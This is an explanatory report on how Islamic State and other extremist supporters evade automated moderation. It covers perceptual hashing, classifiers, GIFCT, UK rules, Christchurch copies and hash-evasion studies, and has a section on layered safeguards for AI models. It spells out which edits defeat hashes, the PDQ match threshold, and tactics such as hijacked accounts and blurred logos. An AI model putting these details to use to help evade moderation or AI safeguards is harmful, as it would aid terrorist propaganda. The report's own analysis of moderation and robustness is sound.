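# How extremist groups adapted to automated moderation, and what that says about adversarial robustness

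## How do platforms detect extremist content automatically?

Automated content moderation uses software to find posts, images, videos and accounts that break an online platform's rules, and often to remove them before anyone complains. Large platforms began using it against extremist material in about 2016, when the Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held territory in Iraq and Syria, was using mainstream social media to spread its videos and find recruits. Platforms have little alternative because there is so much material to check. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed 7.5 million pieces of content under its terrorism rules in the second quarter of 2024. Reports from users help, but some are mistaken, and some users report harmless posts as terrorism to try to get them taken down.

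Extremist groups try to evade automated detection by changing their content, accounts or behaviour. Which changes work depends on what the system measures. Software can check whether a file resembles one the platform has already banned, estimate whether a new post belongs to a banned category, or examine the account that posted it.

### Matching known files

In hash matching, a reviewer first confirms that a video is terrorist propaganda. Software then computes the video's hash, a short string of digits that serves as its fingerprint, and the platform adds the hash to a list. The software hashes every later upload and compares the result with the list, which need not contain the video itself.

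The simplest fingerprint is a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits. It is designed to expose tampering, so changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated fingerprint, with about half of its bits different. This makes it useful for checking a software download but poorly suited to catching a reposted photograph. If a messaging app compresses the photograph a little more, it looks the same to viewers, but thousands of bits in the file change and the fingerprint no longer matches.

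A perceptual hash is a fingerprint of what a file looks or sounds like, and it stays similar when someone changes the file slightly. Facebook (now Meta) published one for images, PDQ, and one for video, TMK+PDQF, which it had developed with Italian academics. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) presented both as ways to tell whether two files are the same or similar without having the original image.

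PDQ first averages the brightness of small patches of the picture, which removes fine detail. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG compression, which rewrites the picture as a sum of wave patterns running from broad to fine. PDQ keeps a 16-by-16 grid of numbers for the broad patterns, finds the median of these 256 numbers, and writes 1 for every number above the median and 0 for the rest. Recompressing the photograph slightly changes all of these numbers, but only a few bits flip because only numbers already close to the median can cross it.

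To compare two PDQ hashes, software counts the positions at which they differ, a figure that engineers call the Hamming distance. The recommended rule is to declare a match at 31 or fewer differences out of 256. Here are 16 bits from the hash of a banned image and the same 16 from a recompressed copy:

```
banned image   1110 0111 0111 1011
new upload     1110 0111 0101 1011
```

One bit in 16 differs. At that rate, the full 256-bit hashes would differ in 16 bits, which is well within the limit, so the software would report a match. Two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128 bits. If the bits were independent coin tosses, the chance of a difference of 31 bits or fewer would be roughly one in 10^37. Accidental matches are more likely than that because real photographs share a lot of structure, such as sky above and ground below. PDQ also produces a quality score, and the usual advice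 is to discard hashes that score 49 or less, because they come from images too uniform to identify.

Platforms choose where to set the limit. An edit that pushes the distance to 40 produces a miss, even if any person would recognise the picture. A higher limit would catch that copy but would also flag more innocent images. Hypha's *Similarity at scale* reproduces a Facebook diagram that orders the wider range of methods from exact hashes, through perceptual hashes such as PDQ, to machine learning. Methods further along this range tolerate more change and find more copies, but they take more computing time.

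Hash matching can detect only material that someone has already reviewed. A platform can review and hash new propaganda sooner by collecting it where it first appears, as Facebook did in its campaign against the Islamic State.

### Scoring new material

Platforms use a classifier, a trained model that scores how likely content is to break a rule, including content never seen before. Engineers collect a large set of posts that reviewers have already labeled, for instance as promoting a terrorist group or not. Training adjusts the model until its scores match the reviewers' labels as often as possible. The model then gives each new post a score, such as a number between 0 and 1, and the platform sets the thresholds at which it acts.

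Suppose a platform sets two thresholds for its classifier's scores, 0.95 for removal and 0.60 for human review. The software removes a post that scores 0.98, sends one that scores 0.70 to a reviewer, and leaves up one that scores 0.20. If the platform lowers the removal threshold to 0.85, the software removes more propaganda, but also more news reports and posts condemning extremist groups, since these can show the same flags and use the same names. Because extremist posts are a tiny share of all uploads, even a small error rate can mean many wrongful removals.

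The term "classifier" covers several tools. *Artificial Intelligence* (Saltman and Gilmour, 2025), a policy brief on violent groups' use of AI, describes two that platforms use widely. Logo recognition looks for a group's emblem or recurring motifs in images. Text classification sorts writing by its content, linguistic features and context. Its targets include recruitment efforts and coded language, meaning words, spellings, emoji or symbols whose banned meaning is clear to insiders but hidden from others. Both tools depend on their training examples, which for a while won't include a group's new emblem or word.

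Human reviewers therefore remain part of the process. They confirm material before its hash goes on a list, label the data that classifiers learn from, judge posts that receive mid-range scores, and hear appeals. Saltman and Gilmour, who both work on counterterrorism for the technology industry, describe automation as a way to deal quickly with overt violations and to route complex abuse to people. They add that training such models should be accompanied by ongoing data collection overseen by subject experts. Reviewers make many mistakes when they work quickly, however, and a classifier trained on their labels learns those mistakes too.

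### Signals from accounts and networks

A banned user can open a new account in minutes and post nothing objectionable for a week. Hashes and content classifiers have no objectionable posts to detect during that week, so platforms also examine behaviour. Saltman and Gilmour give the example of alternate-account detection, which estimates the likelihood that the same person operates two accounts. If one account belongs to a banned user, the platform can act on the other before it posts any propaganda.

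The same approach extends from single accounts to groups of them. Some extremist activity produces no post for a content classifier to score, so analysts also have to look at interactions between users, financing, direct communications and gameplay, according to a GIFCT working-group report (2025). This evidence is harder to disguise than a picture, because an organiser who wants an audience has to stay in touch with it. It is also more ambiguous, because journalists, researchers and worried relatives follow extremist accounts too, and a link between two accounts shows contact but not necessarily support.

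### The shared database

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is a non-profit organisation that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. Its best-known tool is a shared database that addresses a weakness of hash matching, which is that a video one company has identified is still new to every other company. Members add the hashes of terrorist material they find on their own services, without sharing user data, and other members check uploads against these hashes. According to GIFCT, the database accepts both exact and perceptual hashes, and contributors label the type of content and any terrorist group involved.

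The annual report that GIFCT (2025) published for 2024 gives a detailed breakdown of the contents. At the end of that year the database held about 2.3 million hashes, which represented some 408,000 distinct items:

| Type of item | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Images | 330,000 |
| Videos | 78,000 |
| Texts (PDF documents) | 200 |

That is between five and six hashes per item, presumably because members store several kinds of hash and several versions of the same picture. About 91% of the hashes have a label for the behaviour the content shows. Of these, 76% are labelled as glorifying terrorist acts, 17% as graphic violence, 5% as recruitment and instruction, and 2% as imminent threats. Roughly 13% of all hashes relate to particular attacks, chiefly a filmed killing in Udaipur, India, in 2022 and the live-streamed attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019.

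At first, members could add to the database only images and videos from groups on the United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. In 2019 GIFCT widened the criteria to include footage filmed by attackers, and after a review in 2021 it also allowed attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda documents. As a result, material from far-right attackers entered the database later than material from jihadist groups, and mostly in connection with specific attacks. The criteria also favour severe material that many companies agree on, so the database is less likely to include ambiguous content or content from groups on no official list.

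When content matches a hash, each member decides what to do about it under its own rules, so the same video can be removed from one member's service and stay up on another's. Members can record whether they agree with a hash's label, but by the end of 2024 only about 2% of hashes had any such feedback. Outsiders cannot easily check the labels themselves. GIFCT's *Do governments have access to the database?* (2022) states that only technology companies have access, and a hash does not reveal the picture behind it. However, GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* describes how GIFCT brought in terrorism researchers from the START consortium to recommend improvements in transparency and accuracy.

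GIFCT had 33 member platforms at the end of 2024, and its report *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) names seven that joined in 2025, including TikTok, Snap, Roblox and the AI company Anthropic. Most of the internet's small forums, file hosts and chat services are still not members, and the entry conditions help explain why. An applicant needs public rules against terrorism, a working system for reports and appeals, regular transparency reports, a public commitment to human rights and a record of support for civil society groups. It must then sign an information-sharing agreement before it can use the database.

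A company must then build systems to hash its uploads and query the database, and pay someone to review the matches, because each company decides for itself what to do with them. A firm with five employees may have nobody to spare for this work. Some small services have managed it, including the text-sharing site JustPaste.it, but at the end of 2024 some of the 33 members had not connected to the database or started to. The services least able to detect extremist content themselves are also the least likely to benefit from what other companies detect.

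### What the law requires in 2026

Until recently, matching content against hashes of terrorist material was voluntary for platforms in Britain and the European Union. GIFCT lists Meta, Google, Microsoft and X among the members that had connected to its hash database, or were connecting, at the end of 2024. The list does not include Telegram, the messaging service that Islamic State supporters have used heavily.

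Britain is moving towards requiring platforms to detect terrorism content automatically. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to protect users from illegal content, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes codes of practice that describe how. Its first code, in force since March 2025, recommended hash matching only for child sexual abuse material. *Ofcom's proactive technology measures* (Smith, 2025) describes how the regulator's next round of proposals added perceptual hash matching for visual terrorism content. Ofcom's stated aim, in *Pushing platforms to go further* (2025), was to prevent such content "at source".

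Ofcom announced stronger rules on 16 November 2026. Its press release, *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026), leads with child abuse images, but the rules also require platforms to detect terrorist content, according to International Business Times UK's *Porn Sites Face Major Crackdown as UK Forces Platforms To Hunt Down* (2026). The digital-rights campaigner Baker (2026) wrote a day later that the terrorism measure applies to all file-sharing platforms, including many small services that people in Britain can reach. He expects many of them to comply, block British visitors, or ignore the fines and wait for a court order.

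This obligation is flexible. Providers that follow the relevant code count as having complied, but they may use a different method if they can show that it is equally effective, as the UK government explains in a memorandum on the codes. As of early December 2026, the terrorism measure is not yet in force. Changes to a code must lie before Parliament for 40 days, a procedure that also applied to Ofcom's *draft amendments to illegal content codes of practice* (2026), which extended hash matching to intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom can act more directly by issuing a Technology Notice, which requires a particular provider to deal with terrorism content, when it considers this necessary and proportionate. It reports to Parliament every year on its use of these notices (Ofcom, 2025).

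Regulators also monitor how platforms handle content that users flag manually, which is slower than automated detection. X has begun sending Ofcom quarterly reports on its response to flags of suspected hate and terror content, and Ofcom (2026) announced the first in October.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, by contrast, prohibits general monitoring obligations, and Smith sees the British measures as increasingly diverging from it. A separate 2021 EU regulation requires platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order, but it does not require them to use automated tools to find it.

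### Safeguards on AI models

Companies that offer AI models face a related problem, since some users want help with propaganda or planning an attack. Both problems involve adversarial robustness, which is how well a system performs when someone is trying to make it fail.

The safeguards that stop an AI model from helping with harm come in layers. Before release, specialists attack the model to find its weaknesses (red teaming), and developers train it to refuse dangerous requests. Once the model is in use, a filter can check each request before the model receives it. Saltman and Gilmour call this prompt filtering and distinguish it from contextual guardrails, which consider earlier requests in the conversation and can detect patterns that aren't visible in any single message. Another filter can check the answer before the user sees it. The company can also suspend accounts that keep making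 dangerous requests.

Several of these layers closely resemble those used on social media. The filters on requests and answers are often classifiers with thresholds, and action against accounts relies on the same kind of behavioural signals. Hash matching has no close equivalent for models, because a model composes each answer afresh and there is seldom a known file to compare it with. Platforms have no counterpart to trained refusals, because they store and distribute what users make rather than writing it.

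The layers also depend on who runs the model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can filter every exchange and close any account. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and modify it, including by retraining, and the developer's filters and account bans don't apply to those copies. GIFCT's working group on AI, which drew on companies, governments and civil society, listed models without adequate safeguards among the risks that remain whatever other developers do. Its overall conclusion, based on practitioners' judgement rather than a test, was that mitigation efforts "can rarely prevent determined misuse".

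## How did Islamic State supporters respond to automated removal?

The contest between Facebook and the Islamic State's supporters has lasted about ten years and is the best documented of its kind. At the start of 2016, Facebook found almost none of the group's material on its own. That spring, Brian Fishman, a specialist on the Islamic State, joined the company to lead its campaign against the group. The engineers wanted to build classifiers, but Fishman thought Facebook could disrupt the group's official propaganda more directly by getting hold of it first.

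### Blocking propaganda before its first upload

By then the Islamic State was releasing its official videos and bulletins through Telegram channels, and supporters copied them to larger platforms. Fishman (2019), in *Crossroads*, explains that terrorist organisations need outlets that assure followers a release is authentic, so the group had good reason to keep those channels consistent. That consistency also allowed opponents to watch them. Facebook paid contractors to collect new releases on Telegram, then quickly labelled and hashed them. Fishman's team measured its success by time instead of volume, and eventually it was regularly hashing new releases before any supporter had posted a copy.

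Islamic State supporters worked faster to get ahead of the hashing and edited videos so that the hashes would no longer match. Later they began to operate more informally on Facebook, which was probably the hardest change to counter because contractors can collect an official video in advance, but not a post that a sympathiser improvises. Nearly everything known about this phase comes from the people who ran Facebook's response, so the timing and scale of these changes are hard to check.

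Facebook put more than 300 people on the campaign, including engineers and data scientists who could test ideas without waiting for another department. *Hard Questions* (Bickert and Fishman, 2017) describes their work beyond hashing, which included experimental text classifiers, software that searched for accounts related to known extremist ones, and faster detection of new accounts opened by repeat offenders. In just over a year, the proactive rate (the share of removed content that Facebook found before any user reported it) rose from almost nothing to 99%.

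Between January and September 2018 Facebook took down 14.3 million items linked to the Islamic State, al-Qaeda and groups allied with them. People outside the company had flagged only 41,000 of them, according to Fishman. About 60% of the total was old material that Facebook found by searching back through what was already on the platform. The quarterly figures come from Bickert and Fishman (2018), in *Hard Questions*:

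| Quarter of 2018 | Pieces removed | Newly uploaded pieces among them | Median time online for new uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.9 million | 1.2 million | under 1 minute |
| Second | 9.4 million | 2.2 million | about 14 hours |
| Third | 3.0 million | about 2.2 million | under 2 minutes |

The median rose to 14 hours in the second quarter even though Facebook's detection had improved. Facebook had just fixed a bug that had stopped it removing some banned content, and had introduced new detection systems. It caught nearly twice as many new uploads as before, including posts of a kind that it had previously missed altogether and that had therefore never counted towards the median. The proactive rate also leaves out posts that nobody found, so a rate of 99% means only that users had reported very few of the posts that Facebook removed.

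Facebook's classifiers also took too long to retrain and deploy. When supporters changed their methods, the team often changed what its human reviewers did instead, because that was quicker. These manual changes produced no systematic data on how supporters reacted, so even Facebook, which was best placed to observe them, has an incomplete record of which countermeasures worked and for how long.

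### Inside a propaganda group

A criminal case in Chicago provides evidence from the supporters' side. The Khattab Media Foundation was an online group that had sworn allegiance to the Islamic State and made propaganda for it. In March 2018 one of its members, Ashraf Al Safoo, helped an undercover FBI employee join its private chat groups. This gave the FBI more than 1,000 pages of messages going back to June 2017. The criminal complaint, *United States of America v. Ashraf Al Safoo* (Hergenroeder, 2018), quotes them at length.

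Khattab had about 21 people in its staff group, with separate divisions for writing, design, production, audio and uploading to several platforms. The members expected platforms to close their accounts. When YouTube removed a video in February 2018, Al Safoo responded, "Very normal." To keep posting, they stocked shared "banks" of accounts and hijacked others from ordinary users. They posted in bursts at agreed times, copying prepared messages so that each account would put out as much as possible before the platform closed it. One member argued that taking an hour to hijack an account was better than taking a minute to open one, because hijacked accounts lasted longer.

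Supporters also learned from their mistakes. One designer used an online translator for a threat to behead Donald Trump, and it produced an English offer to kiss and hug him. Several members of Khattab worked on translation.

Khattab's members also read what the platforms published. In April 2018 Al Safoo shared an article reporting that Facebook had removed or put warnings on 1.9 million items in three months. Facebook had published its figures for that quarter to show the public that its enforcement was working. Bickert and Fishman mention an alleged Islamic State supporter, quite possibly Al Safoo, who used those figures to warn others that posting on Facebook was getting harder and suggested that they get hijacked accounts.

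A judge found Al Safoo guilty in 2025 on charges that included unauthorised access to computers, and sentenced him to 25 years in prison in April 2026, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Chicago Man Sentenced to 25 Years in Prison*).

### How long do accounts last?

Outside researchers can't see a platform's removal decisions, so they follow accounts and note which ones disappear. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit that studies extremism, did this on Facebook for 87 days from April to July 2020. In *The Propaganda Pipeline*, Ayad (2020) traced 288 accounts that supported the Islamic State and concluded that one user controlled 90 of them. Facebook removed 62 of those 90 and left up 28 that were essentially identical. The accounts were recognisable as a set because they shared the same biography and most listed Facebook as their employer.

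By late May this network had shared 50 videos, which drew more than 34,000 views. It often disguised official releases as ordinary news footage, and Ayad says the disguises kept them online. Many of the network's followers shared official videos without disguising them. Those posting in languages such as Indonesian, Somali and Albanian seemed to face less moderation than the Arabic accounts did. One posted an unaltered bomb-making video, which Facebook removed within a day of ISD reporting it.

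Facebook told ISD that its normal processes had removed 250 of the 288 accounts (about 87%) and missed 30, which leaves eight unexplained. The network was still posting at the end despite these removals.

In *Extremists are Seeping Back into the Mainstream*, a study for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), McDonald (2022) tracked more cautious supporters on mainstream platforms for nine months. More than half of the accounts he identified at the start stayed online and active throughout. He doesn't say how many accounts that was, so the figure can't be compared directly with Ayad's. Nearly all the accounts belonged to individuals in loose networks, who avoided looking like official outlets because platforms would have banned those quickly. They used quotations, symbols and obscured images to signal their views to one another. Informal posting, which supporters had turned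 to under pressure from Facebook's hashing, had become their usual way of operating.

Some of these individuals formed unofficial media outlets, which make or translate propaganda under their own brands without the group's approval. In early 2025 there were at least 93 of them, working in more than 20 languages. About 60% had produced something new in the previous six months, and 47 appeared to have a single administrator. Their accounts fared very differently across platforms. Ten accounts that researchers followed on X typically lasted less than 72 hours. On Facebook, one outlet had gathered more than 22,000 followers since October 2023, and its 80 short videos had drawn 1.6 million views.

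ISD's latest survey, *Coordinating Through Chaos* (Ayad, 2026), was published on 26 February 2026 and covered 500 accounts, channels and websites, 350 of them Facebook accounts, for a month from December 2025. Ayad found that the tactics for getting past moderation were "unchanged" and still worked, while posts by individual "influencers" were drawing more engagement than ISD had recorded before. One Facebook video with the group's logo blurred had more than 77,000 views, and another with the logo of an official Islamic State media centre unobscured had more than 8,000.

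The news site 404 Media reported the survey under the headline *The Islamic State Is Using AI to Resurrect Dead Leaders* (2026). Supporters had used AI to make videos of dead leaders and had remade old propaganda films with characters from the children's game Roblox. They kept these new kinds of propaganda online mostly through familiar methods.

### Cheap accounts and shared lessons

Islamic State supporters can post several versions of a video, see which ones stay up, and copy those. They can do this even if most of them know little about how detection works. As a group, they are what security researchers call an adaptive attacker, someone who changes method based on how a defence responds.

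When Facebook deleted a video posted by the 2020 network, another account posted it again and told followers that the earlier copy was gone. Ayad found no tutorial on disguising videos, yet the network's followers used much the same disguises, apparently because they had seen that videos disguised that way stayed up. Anyone could contribute to this process, including people who ran an outlet alone, and nobody had to approve an experiment or understand why it had worked.

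Supporters deliberately taught more complicated skills. In 2020 one account shared a tutorial, more than three hours long, on hijacking Facebook accounts. It got 333 views in under eight hours. A Facebook page that served as a library of such tutorials gained 835 followers in about a month. The audiences were small, but each viewer who learned the method could take over several accounts and pass some on. Three years earlier, Khattab's members had advertised a course in uploading propaganda. Organisers of "raids", in which supporters flood the comments on an enemy's page, also made a 15-minute video reviewing past raids so that others could learn from them.

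Removal does stop some experiments. One outlet that used AI to redraw scenes from Islamic State videos in a cartoon style was popular with supporters, but it did not survive repeated removals from Telegram and Facebook. Its failure did little harm to the wider movement, because dozens of other outlets were trying different things. Experiments are riskier for a platform, because a mistake can delete thousands of legitimate posts.

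Accounts are also easy to replace. The user behind the 90 accounts kept some empty as spares. When Facebook suspended his main account, he used the surviving ones to direct followers to its replacement the same day. Another user boasted of having 100 hijacked accounts: "They delete one account, and I replace it with 10 others." That may be exaggerated, but ISD linked seven accounts to that user.

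Some groups specialise in supplying accounts, and one has claimed to have seized as many as 7,000 and given them to supporters. Another gives each recruit an account and forbids them to use personal ones. Its recruits must post prepared material at set times and forward the links as a record of attendance. Losing an account barely hinders these recruits, because the group can provide another.

An audience used to be harder to replace than an account, but supporters have found ways to keep theirs after a ban. They open backup pages and advertise them while the main page is still up. In October 2025, a pro-Islamic State news outlet took over a Telegram channel that had previously documented the life of a married couple. The channel had more than 286,000 subscribers when Ayad examined it. Many of them had presumably signed up for the couple, so the number is weak evidence of support for the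 group. Even so, the outlet could return from a ban with a large audience already in place.

### Why have the tactics changed so little?

The main methods of evasion in 2026 were hijacked and spare accounts, disguised videos, altered text and links to other platforms, all of which ISD had described in 2020. However, when ISD presented Ayad's 2026 survey on its website, it wrote that the group was "continuing to evolve its tactical playbook". The survey describes one tactic as new, the use of Facebook's "professional mode", which lets a profile reach an unlimited number of followers. But supporters were already using that setting in early 2025, and it helps them to spread propaganda more than to hide it.

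Supporters may have kept these methods because they still work. Accounts that use them survive, sometimes for months, but so do accounts that use none of them. Showing that a disguise keeps a video online would require comparing disguised and undisguised copies of the same video, posted at the same time from similar accounts, which none of these studies did.

The best evidence on undisguised material is *Forgetting the basics?* (McCafferty, 2026), which identified 158 prolific pro-Islamic State accounts on Facebook in January 2026. All of them were still active in March. They posted official videos, newsletters and well-known slogans with little attempt to hide them, including old releases whose hashes should already be in GIFCT's shared database. This suggests that supporters often didn't need to evade Facebook's detection. McCafferty attributes this to cuts in moderation and says Facebook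 could largely solve the problem by returning to its earlier practices. Ayad also blamed the cuts when he spoke to 404 Media, but his own survey leaves open whether engagement rose because of weaker moderation, the way platforms promote posts, or adjustments by the supporters.

Researchers may also keep finding the same tactics because they keep looking for them. Ayad's team found Facebook accounts through simple keyword searches and then followed their connections. His 2020 study sorted the tactics into six categories, and he was still using five of them in 2025. McCafferty sampled prolific accounts with obvious signs of allegiance, 48 of which had the group's symbols in their profile pictures. Neither sample was likely to include a supporter who avoided the usual words, symbols and contacts, or one whose account Facebook had closed within minutes, so these studies can miss both the most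 successful evasion and the most effective enforcement.

The Khattab messages are a partial check on this, because the FBI got them from inside a group rather than by searching for familiar signs. They contain the same spare accounts, hijacked accounts and prepared posts that ISD later described, so the researchers' list was accurate for its time. But the messages stop in 2018, so they can't show what careful supporters have invented since.

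Weaker enforcement explains more of the 2026 evidence than the other two explanations do, since it accounts for both the open posting and the old tactics. It also fits the earlier history, in which supporters changed their methods when Facebook began blocking their videos before the first upload. They would have less reason to change them if the blocking stopped. The same outlets that lasted for months on Facebook in early 2025 struggled to last three days on X, which suggests that the success of their methods depended on how strictly each platform enforced its rules.

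But nobody outside Facebook has measured how much its enforcement declined, and the cuts can't explain everything. Bengali accounts had the highest engagement with unaltered videos in the 2026 survey and appeared to face less moderation than accounts in other languages. Ayad had seen a similar gap between languages in 2020, well before the cuts.

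## Why do altered images, videos and audio get past detection?

On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. By then Facebook was routinely hashing Islamic State videos before supporters could post them, but this footage first appeared on Facebook itself, so Facebook could not hash it in advance. Over the next day people repeatedly uploaded it, often as altered media, meaning images, video or audio edited in ways that may evade detection but leave the content recognisable to people.

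### The first 24 hours after Christchurch

The live broadcast had fewer than 200 views, and Facebook received the first report 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook took the video down within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police. By then it had about 4,000 views, and a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

Facebook's classifiers had missed the broadcast too. Rosen, then Facebook's vice-president for product management, explained in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that a classifier needs thousands of examples to learn from, and that footage of this kind is rare. He also worried that the software might flag thousands of live-streamed video games that look much like a filmed shooting, and that reviewers might then overlook a real attack.

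Once Facebook had the original video, it hashed the file and began checking uploads against the hash. Sonderby's *Update on New Zealand* reported that the company removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours. It blocked more than 1.2 million of them at upload and took down the other 300,000 or so after they were posted. Attempted uploads to YouTube peaked at one per second, according to The Atlantic's *Why The New Zealand Shooting Video Keeps Circulating* (2019).

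So 80% of the copies that Facebook removed never appeared on the site. That is a good result for matching that started from nothing, but it covers only the copies Facebook found. If another 500,000 had gone unnoticed, the share blocked at upload would fall to 60%, and nobody outside the company can say whether the number missed was higher or lower than that. Just Security's *Sizing Up Facebook's New Disclosures About the Christchurch Shooting* noted that Facebook also had not disclosed how long the copies stayed up or how many people engaged with them. The 1.2 million figure counts uploads rather than people, and some people whose first attempt failed probably tried again.

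Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video and shared them with other companies through GIFCT's database. There were almost 1,900 removed copies per version on average, so most people were evidently reposting a version that someone else had made. Hash matching can stop those reposts, so the difficulty was in detecting new versions.

### Why screen recordings were harder to match

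Many of the new versions were recordings of a screen. Filming a monitor with a phone also captures the edge of the monitor, the glare and the angle of the camera. Screen-recording software can capture the browser window around the video. Facebook traced many of the copies back to the one posted on 8chan partly because they showed the same bookmarks toolbar.

Shrinking a video within the frame or tilting it slightly makes little difference to a viewer, but it changes the broad pattern of light and dark. A perceptual hash summarises the whole frame, so the hash changes too.

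When someone alters a video, the soundtrack often changes less than the picture. Facebook used an experimental audio-matching system to find copies whose picture had changed too much for its existing tools, but it did not publish how many it caught this way. Audio matching can't find copies that someone has muted or set to music.

Rosen blamed the variety of versions on two groups. A core of "bad actors" kept uploading versions edited to defeat Facebook's detection. A much broader group made matching harder without meaning to. They filmed a report playing on television, recorded their screen to send the clip to a friend, or re-cut the video to draw visitors to a website. Some wanted to celebrate the attack, while others were curious or wanted to condemn it. Facebook did not say how many of the 800 versions came from each group, so we can't tell how much of the problem was deliberate evasion.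 The case still shows that a detection system can fail badly against people who aren't trying to beat it.

Islamic State propaganda had not spread this way. Rosen noted that it circulates among committed followers and that television channels don't rebroadcast it. Just Security observed that versions of the Christchurch video multiplied faster than jihadist videos usually do, and suggested that jihadist groups may control their brand more strictly. A group that wants its releases to look official has a reason to discourage supporters from re-editing them.

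### How much change can a hash tolerate?

Laboratory researchers know exactly how many altered copies they made, so they can measure the share that escapes detection, which can't be calculated from Facebook's figures. Interest in such tests grew in 2021, when governments and technology companies were considering software that would scan people's phones for illegal images. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) altered images so that perceptual hashes would no longer match them, without using any knowledge of the hashes' inner workings. They succeeded with more than 99.9% of the images while preserving their content. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of phone scanning, described related work by Hao and colleagues and warned that a change that defeats one hash is likely to defeat many others.

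These attacks used calculated changes, but ordinary editing can be enough to evade detection. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, compared Facebook's PDQ, Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Apple's NeuralHash. All three coped with compression and resizing but had trouble with filters and rotation.

In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, the broadest recent evaluation, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested 35 ways of fingerprinting images, audio and video. For images, they built a registry of 98,985 pictures, mostly product photographs from an online marketplace. They altered 2,000 of these in 35 ways and checked how often each method found the original. To test the methods fairly, they set each one's threshold so that only about one comparison in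 ten million would produce a false match.

PDQ found the original for 49.5% of the altered images. The best method, a neural network trained specifically to recognise copies, found 75.5%. These percentages depend on the mix of edits that the team chose, so they don't estimate how much propaganda gets through on a real platform. The pattern of failures is more informative:

- **Changes to quality or colour.** Almost every method coped with compression, resizing and changes of brightness.
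- **Changes to geometry.** Moderate cropping or rotation defeated PDQ and most similar hashes, while the trained networks usually still found the original.
- **Pictures inside other pictures.** When the banned image became one part of a larger scene, the hashes found nothing and even the best network often failed.

Kazempourradi and colleagues say the last failure occurs because each method produces one description of the whole image. If most of the image is new, so is most of the description.

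Their video tests included simulated screen recordings, the format that had troubled Facebook in 2019. TMK+PDQF, a video tool that Facebook published later that year, ranked the correct original first for 99% of them. A second Facebook tool, which compares individual frames using the ordinary PDQ limit, never ranked the original first. TMK+PDQF combines information from frames across the whole clip, which may be why it performed better. But at the threshold the team used, it also wrongly matched 6.6% of clips that weren't in the registry, against 3.2% for the other tool. These error rates are rough because the registry held only 120 video clips.

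Audio fingerprints still worked after compression and moderate noise, but small changes in pitch or speed defeated every method that identifies a particular recording. One method still worked after those changes because it describes what a sound is like instead of identifying the recording, but it failed with added background noise.

Kazempourradi and colleagues also simulated an expert attacker who knows how the detector works and calculates the smallest change that will defeat it. Faint changes evaded PDQ for nearly all test images, and even fainter ones defeated the trained networks. The 2021 warning that such changes carry over between hashes held up only in part. Changes calculated against several networks fooled some of the others but not PDQ. On video, calculated changes fooled the networks but not the older hashes, which still matched every clip. Simple edits did defeat those hashes,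 so an extremist who wants to repost a banned video has little need to calculate changes.

Replacing PDQ with a trained network would catch more ordinary edits, but the networks that were best at recognising copies were also the easiest to trick into a false match. With small changes to an unrelated picture, the team could get the top-scoring network to match it to a chosen registered image 87% of the time. Someone could use that weakness to get innocent pictures blocked on a social platform. The strongest networks were also trained on data licensed only for non-commercial research, so a small company can't simply adopt them.

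A defence can make calculated attacks much harder. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, added two steps to eight existing neural-network hashes. When someone uploads a picture, the system adds random noise to it and to the stored original, compares the pair many times, and takes the majority result. The second step comes before the original is public, when its owner alters it very slightly so that later copies will match more reliably. Together, the two steps cut the success rate of an attacker who knew everything about the system from 98.6% to 11.8%, and that of an attacker without inside knowledge from 20.6% to 1.3%.

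The second step would be hard to use against terrorist propaganda, because the defender has to prepare the image before anyone else has it. A platform can't do that with a video that the Islamic State releases on Telegram. With only the first step, the informed attacker still succeeded 43.8% of the time and the uninformed one 18%. Some hashes also became worse at recognising ordinary edits, such as crops and rotations. One went from missing 0.5% of these edits to missing 23.6% once it had both defences.

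### Five techniques on TikTok

A platform that doesn't recognise a file can still use classifiers to look for a flag, a face or a phrase, so supporters of extremist groups have to get past those as well. Karo, Divon and Hallinan (2026), in *The TikTok Caliphate*, studied how supporters of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda do this on TikTok. Between January and July 2024 they searched the platform from an anonymous account for names, events and symbols linked to the two groups. They saved the relevant videos they found and let TikTok's recommendations lead them to more. In all they collected more than 300 videos in English or Arabic that explicitly supported jihadist groups, and sorted what they saw into five techniques:

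| Technique | What supporters did |
|---|---|
| Audio camouflage | Altered the sound of banned chants, or gave them harmless titles |
| Meme infiltration | Put propaganda into jokes, game footage and other popular formats |
| Blurred intent | Blurred or covered banned people and symbols |
| Emoji codes | Used emoji to signal allegiance |
| Bait-and-switch | Opened with something harmless and revealed the extremist message later |

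Many videos combined several of these. Apart from emoji, which belong to coded language, each technique exploits a different limit of automated detection.

Blurring works mainly against classifiers. Logo recognition depends on an emblem's shape and detail, and a blur removes some of that detail. Viewers can still work out what the logo is from the colours, the setting or the soundtrack. A small blur should affect a hash much less. In Kazempourradi and colleagues' tests of partial edits, a leading copy-detection network almost always still matched the picture when the edit covered a tiny part of it, and usually failed when the edit covered a large part. If an old Islamic State video stays online with only its logo blurred, the platform may not be checking it against the right hashes.

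Supporters alter sound in ways that audio fingerprints handle badly, but so do ordinary TikTok users, who post slowed-down songs because they like the effect. A platform therefore can't treat altered audio as a sign of extremism. Titles are even easier to change, and supporters have given propaganda chants the names of love songs.

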